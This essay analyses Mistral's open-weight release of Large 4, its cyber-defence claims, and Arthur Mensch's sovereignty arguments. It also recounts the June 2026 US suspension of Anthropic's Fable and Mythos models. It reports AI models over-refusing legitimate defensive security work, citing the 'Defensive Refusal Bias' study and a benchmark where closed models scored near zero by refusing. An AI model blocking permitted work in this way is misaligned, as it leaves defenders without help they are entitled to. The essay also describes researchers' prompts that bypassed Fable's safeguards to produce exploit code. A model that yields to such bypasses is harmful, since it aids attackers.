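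Open models also lag behind closed ones. AISI says the most capable models in its evaluations have consistently been closed. CFG cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models are about three months behind on average, and it put Mistral's own models, before Large 4, six to twelve months behind the leaders. Watching closed models therefore gives governments some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do, but three months is a short time for a hospital or a power company to prepare.

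If companies judge each release only by what it adds to the last one, the abilities available to criminals can grow a great deal without any single release seeming dangerous. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, outscore Large 4 on the index of finding and patching software flaws, so Mistral can fairly say that its release changed little. DeepSeek might say the same of its own model, compared with whatever came before it.

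A common standard would help, but CFG says the industry has none. After OpenAI delayed an open-weight release for extra safety testing, DeepSeek and Alibaba published comparable models without presenting equivalent evaluations.

### Whether open weights help cyber defenders

Mistral now bases much of its safety case on cybersecurity. Defenders often have to reproduce a flaw to prove that it is real. This looks much like an attack, so closed models may refuse to help. After the July breach, Hugging Face's team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Cisco Talos says that switching delayed the response and that most organisations would not have had the expertise to do it.

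Campbell, Kale and colleagues studied the problem in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, using 2,390 real examples from an American student competition in defending networks. Models refused about 11% of requests in neutral language and about 31% of those that used attackers' vocabulary. When users also said that they had authorisation, refusals rose to 50%. A summary of the study by Promptfoo, a company that sells AI testing tools, is also titled *Defensive Refusal Bias* and lists the affected models as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which are now old. Llama is an open-weight model, so the refusals come from how companies train models, and they affect open models as well as closed ones. The advantage of open weights is that a defender can change the behaviour.

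Mistral's most striking evidence comes from a test in which a model must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then patch it. Large 4 scored 82%, which Mistral called the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero "because they refuse to perform the task". That explanation is Mistral's own, but it is very likely right. Graders clearly preferred Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's, and a model that good at coding would be unlikely to fail almost every task for lack of skill. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) also reported that revised tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis support Mistral's claims about cybersecurity, although the tests show that Large 4 has weaknesses in programming.

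If refusals explain the gap, the ranking reflects how often models refuse as well as how skilled they are. A defender in the middle of an attack may not care why a model fails to help, but the result does not show that Large 4 is more skilled at security than the models it beat. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, overstated the case when he told Nolan that it was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular", since Mistral's own chart puts two Chinese models ahead on the broader index.

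The 82% score also weakens the argument that the release added little risk. Reproducing a flaw is often the first step in exploiting it, and anyone can now download the model with the highest score. Ortiz notes that Large 4 is too large to run on a desktop or laptop and may be impractical even for some universities. Its size stops casual criminals from using it, as well as small organisations that need to defend themselves, but it would not stop a well-funded attacker.

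Defenders could also avoid refusals without anyone publishing weights. During the October preview, Mistral gave cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities a version of Large 4 with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". A company with a closed model could do the same for defenders it had vetted. They would still lose access if the company later withdrew the model, which is a separate argument for open weights.

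### Whether Mensch would withhold a model

In 2024, Mensch said he could foresee no capability that would make him withhold a model, and he does not appear to have taken this back. He meant withholding for safety, since Mistral already kept some weights private for commercial reasons.

Mistral has become more cautious than Mensch was in his answer. Giving state authorities early access to a model has little point if nothing they find could affect its release. Yet on the day Mistral announced the testing, it promised to release the weights at the end of October, and it named no result that would change that plan. If the testers had found something serious, Mistral could have fixed it, delayed the release or published the weights anyway, and outsiders cannot know which it would have chosen.

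## The argument that open weights protect independence

Mensch also argues that publishing weights protects users' independence. He says AI is becoming a main source of economic and political power, so states and companies should build on open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. If they use closed models instead, he argues, the makers can monitor them, restrict their use or cut them off.

He stated the first premise most strongly in June 2026, when he compared AI to oil in the twentieth century and called it "about to become the major source of leverage and power in the world", according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*. His figures are shaky. He told the parliamentary inquiry in May that Europe would soon spend the equivalent of 10% of its wages on AI, or about a trillion euros, but he extrapolated the 10% from Mistral, an AI company.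 In the same testimony, published by the Assemblée nationale, he put the revenue at stake at about 8 trillion a year, nearly as much as Europe's whole wage bill, which he told CNBC was around 9 trillion. However, the argument only requires AI to become important, which few people doubt.

### What "sovereignty" covers

Mensch uses "independence" for three benefits that do not always occur together. The first is security of supply, so that the model will still work tomorrow. The second is privacy, so that outsiders do not see the user's data. The third is preventing a few companies from gaining too much power over everyone else.

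If a bank runs an open-weight model on rented American servers, nobody can withdraw the model, but the servers' owner can still shut off the machines. The bank could keep its files private and its service running by installing a closed model on its own servers, as Mistral allows with Medium 3, even though the public never gets the weights. Supply and privacy therefore depend on the customer holding the weights and controlling the machines. Publishing the weights matters more for the third benefit, because any company can then host or adapt the model without asking its maker.

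### How the argument developed

In April 2024 Mensch was mostly arguing for a strong European company. "We can't have a strategic dependency," he said in a New York Times profile, which DT Next reprinted as *Europe's AI 'champion' eyes tech giants in US*. Without a European champion, he added, "the road map gets set by the US". At a French Senate hearing that May he tied this argument to open models. According to French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview*, he said the natural course of events would leave four companies with "the keys to this technology", and that Mistral offered a portable alternative.

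In January 2025, Berthelot and Lacqua (2025) reported that Mistral would target European firms worried about companies outside the EU handling their data. At the Paris summit a few weeks later, the French government presented Campus IA, a huge data-centre project in which Mistral has a stake. A deputy told the inquiry that an Abu Dhabi fund had put in 35 billion and that Nvidia was a partner, which suggests that building in France did not require French money or control. Mensch replied that Mistral's role was very minor, and that the site would supply the largest cloud companies as well as Mistral.

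Mensch began to emphasize the off switch at London Tech Week in 2025, where he warned about American firms "having the keys" and said "you don't want to leave it to another country". In January 2026 he told students at École Polytechnique that importing 80% of the technology from the United States and China would endanger industry. He also called defence and influence over thought matters of sovereignty, and stressed influence again in New Delhi in February.

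In his May testimony, Mensch said that Europe obviously could not compete without outside suppliers and that people should stop confusing sovereignty with isolation. He wanted Europe to gain bargaining power by making and exporting some digital services, which it could withhold in a dispute, instead of importing them all. On 8 July the inquiry adopted a report that, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* (2026), described France as "vassalisée", close to the "vassal state" he had warned of.

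By that summer he was also describing the suppliers as a political threat. He told a Paris conference that companies could become "state-like" and suppress competition unless most people built on open source. "The alternative to open source winning is actually a pretty dark world," he said, as Joel Khalili reported in WIRED.

### What closed suppliers can see and do

In July Mensch warned businesses that suppliers of closed models were forcing customers to let them keep data, and that this gave the suppliers "immense leverage". He wrote that some labs "have a track record of going after their most successful customers" using this data, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat*.

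Parts of this are well supported. Anthropic acknowledged that it required 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* reports that in 2025 Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf while building a rival product, Claude Code. So a supplier can cut off a customer for commercial reasons, with no government involved. But Mensch offered no evidence that labs use customers' data to choose which customers to compete with, and a lab could learn from news reports that coding tools are profitable.

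Anthropic said it needed to keep the data to study and stop attempts to get around the model's safeguards. This also complicates his complaint, because a customer who runs a model privately escapes that monitoring.

Governments can cut people off too. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) cites the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The council wrote the note in response to a much larger case.

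### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in America or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order did not explain the security concern in any detail.

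The government said it feared that hostile actors would bypass Fable's safeguards. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that did so. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the government approved Mythos's return to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos to partners abroad. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI,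 says the order was the first time a government had intervened to suspend general access to a model.

Nothing public suggests that Washington was trying to pressure Europe. According to InfoQ (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable to return "as soon as possible". But Mensch's argument does not depend on hostile intent. European users lost a service because of a decision they had no say in, and Americans got the more powerful version back first.

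On 17 June, five days after the order, Mensch joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at a G7 lunch in Evian. That week he wrote that Mistral existed to keep AI "outside of centralized control exercised by states or corporations". In a lighter tone, Mistral's new marketing chief thanked "Anthropic and the US government" for showing why the company was interesting.

### Whether local models could have filled the gap

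An open-weight model could have done the work in Amazon's report. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, identified the same flaws and produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing that the order was unnecessary, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test.

They probably could not for the most advanced security work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and Mensch did not offer a match for it. "Today, we do not yet own the best language models," he wrote that week, adding that Mistral had kept narrowing the gap. He promised a new open-weight model that summer, but Large 4 came only in October. *« On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) also reported the promise.

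A company that already ran an open-weight model would have lost nothing on 12 June. One that relied on Fable and had no local model would have needed chips, engineers and time to set one up, and for a nineteen-day suspension it was easier to switch to one of Anthropic's older models. Local weights would have been much more useful if every American model had been suspended, or if the suspension had lasted a year.

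At most, open weights protect a customer's access to the model it already has. A government may be unable to take back weights that have been released, but it can still stop a company in its territory from publishing new ones. A ministry using the old weights would still have a working system, but that system would fall further behind newer models every month.

### Why nobody can recall the weights either

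Anthropic fixed the problem by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic could apply it to every user because every request passed through systems the company controlled.

If Fable's weights had been public, the suspension would not have affected anyone who already had a copy, and the new classifier would have applied to them only if they chose to install it. A company can use the same control over access to cut off a ministry in Paris or to withdraw a dangerous model, and it gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

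The recall of Fable in June supports Mensch's argument, because it seems to have achieved little. If weaker models could find the same flaws, removing Fable did not stop attackers from finding them. If such abilities always arise at every company at once, as he had told the inquiry, recalling one model will rarely help. But by Anthropic's account, Mythos's abilities did not arise at every company at once. The ability to recall a model matters most when no other model can do the same harm, which is also when users have the most to lose from being cut off.

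As a compromise, a company could give the weights to vetted hospitals, ministries and banks without publishing them. Because these customers would hold the weights themselves, they could keep using the model if service were suspended, and far fewer copies would be impossible to recall. This would spread power less than open release, because the company would still decide whom to trust with the weights.

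### Military code and military use

A month before the suspension, Mensch told the inquiry that France could not consider letting Mythos scan its army's code. He said this would create a practically irreversible dependence. Scanning code for security flaws produces a list of ways to attack the system. If the army used a closed service, both its code and that list could pass through an American company's computers.

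A deputy's question published by the Assemblée nationale cited Mensch's warning in connection with talks on giving the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. The deputy feared entrusting the country's weaknesses to a company under American law, but also thought a tool that finds flaws before criminals do would give citizens real protection. Refusing a Mythos scan leaves the flaws in place, and an enemy may also have a tool that can find them. To test Mensch's claim that Mistral's models find the same flaws, the army could run them on public code that Mythos has already examined.

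Later that month Pope Leo criticised the use of AI in warfare and called for international regulation. Mensch replied that Europe's adversaries were already using AI and that "we do need to have our own capabilities", according to RTÉ's *Mistral CEO rejects Pope Leo's AI criticism* (2026). He had told the inquiry that Russia used AI heavily in drones and that France could not deter it without autonomous systems of its own. This is a serious argument against giving up military AI unilaterally, but it does not answer the Pope's call for international rules, which would aim to bind Europe's adversaries too.

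Mensch also told the inquiry that Mistral explains to the French army how reliable its products are but claims no say over how the army uses them, because the army has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. Anthropic took a different view and refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

Mensch's position follows from the idea that a supplier should not control its customers. But it removes one of the few outside checks on a state, which is hard to reconcile with keeping AI out of centralised state control. The appeal to democracy also applies only to the armies Mistral chooses to supply, because a dictatorship can use the weights once they are public.

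### Mistral's own dependence

Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, points out that Mistral relies on American technology to pursue the leading models. Its chips come from Nvidia, which is also an investor, and Microsoft took a small stake in 2024. Mensch told the Senate that the American cloud companies were "both competitors and partners", and in 2026 Mistral still used the big cloud providers outside Europe.

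Mensch does not deny any of this. He told the inquiry that American funds held less than 30% of Mistral, and that he would have been delighted to take European money but there was none. In *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026), a CNBC interview, he said that dependence on foreign chips was "not that much of a problem" because every region needs the others. Chipmakers, for example, need machines from the Dutch company ASML. He hopes more European data centres will eventually persuade chipmakers to build factories nearby.

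The two kinds of dependence differ in how quickly a cutoff takes effect. If Washington stopped selling chips to France, the ones Mistral already owns would keep running, whereas Fable's users lost their service the same day. But a chip embargo would hinder the growth that Mensch considers urgent. Mistral plans to reach 200 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030, and Mensch says Europe has only two years to build.

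His plans for that capacity are also in tension with his warnings. In May he told deputies that American companies were monopolising Europe's electricity for AI. Three weeks later CNBC asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic could rent computing power from Mistral, and he said "absolutely". Renting to them would keep some of the profit in Europe, but they would still be using Europe's electricity.

### Chinese models and Mistral's sales

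If the aim is only to avoid being cut off, downloaded weights from China work as well as weights from France, because Beijing can't switch off a copy of DeepSeek on a server in Lyon. WIRED reports that Chinese models are driving much of the growth in open-weight use. On stage with Mensch in *Who Controls AI?* (2026), Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, said that a country can take open technology from abroad and make it its own, though he would want it to come from a country he trusts.

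Mensch therefore needs other arguments for a European model. He told the inquiry that models carry "a certain politics", so importing them means accepting choices made in the United States or China. He also said that money spent on imports pays for research elsewhere. Those are reasonable grounds for preferring Mistral, but a European model is not necessarily better at resisting foreign influence. The Next Web cites an Estonian study, reported by the Financial Times, in which Mistral's top model ranked around 47th of 60 at filtering Russian disinformation. France plans to give every civil servant an assistant that runs on Mistral's models.

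The argument also directly promotes Mistral's products. The company's home page calls Mistral "#1 in Sovereign AI", and in his July warning Mensch recommended the kind of systems that Mistral offers through its Studio and Forge products. He asked the inquiry to direct more public spending towards European AI when public bodies already supplied about 20% of Mistral's software revenue. His best reply is the practical example he gave CNBC, that Mistral was helping Singapore build a system so that "if we are to disappear well they can still produce the technology". Customers can test this by checking whether they could run their own systems without Mistral.

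Open weights protect users from losing access to a model more than they reduce the concentration of power. Many organisations can use an open model, but only a few can afford to train the next one. Mensch put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at 50 billion dollars over five years. At the July event he said that companies and countries would have to combine their investments to build large open models. In August, Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* announced a coalition to secure long-term European computing capacity. If it succeeds, Europe will have a stronger supplier of its own, but most users will still depend on a few companies for new models.
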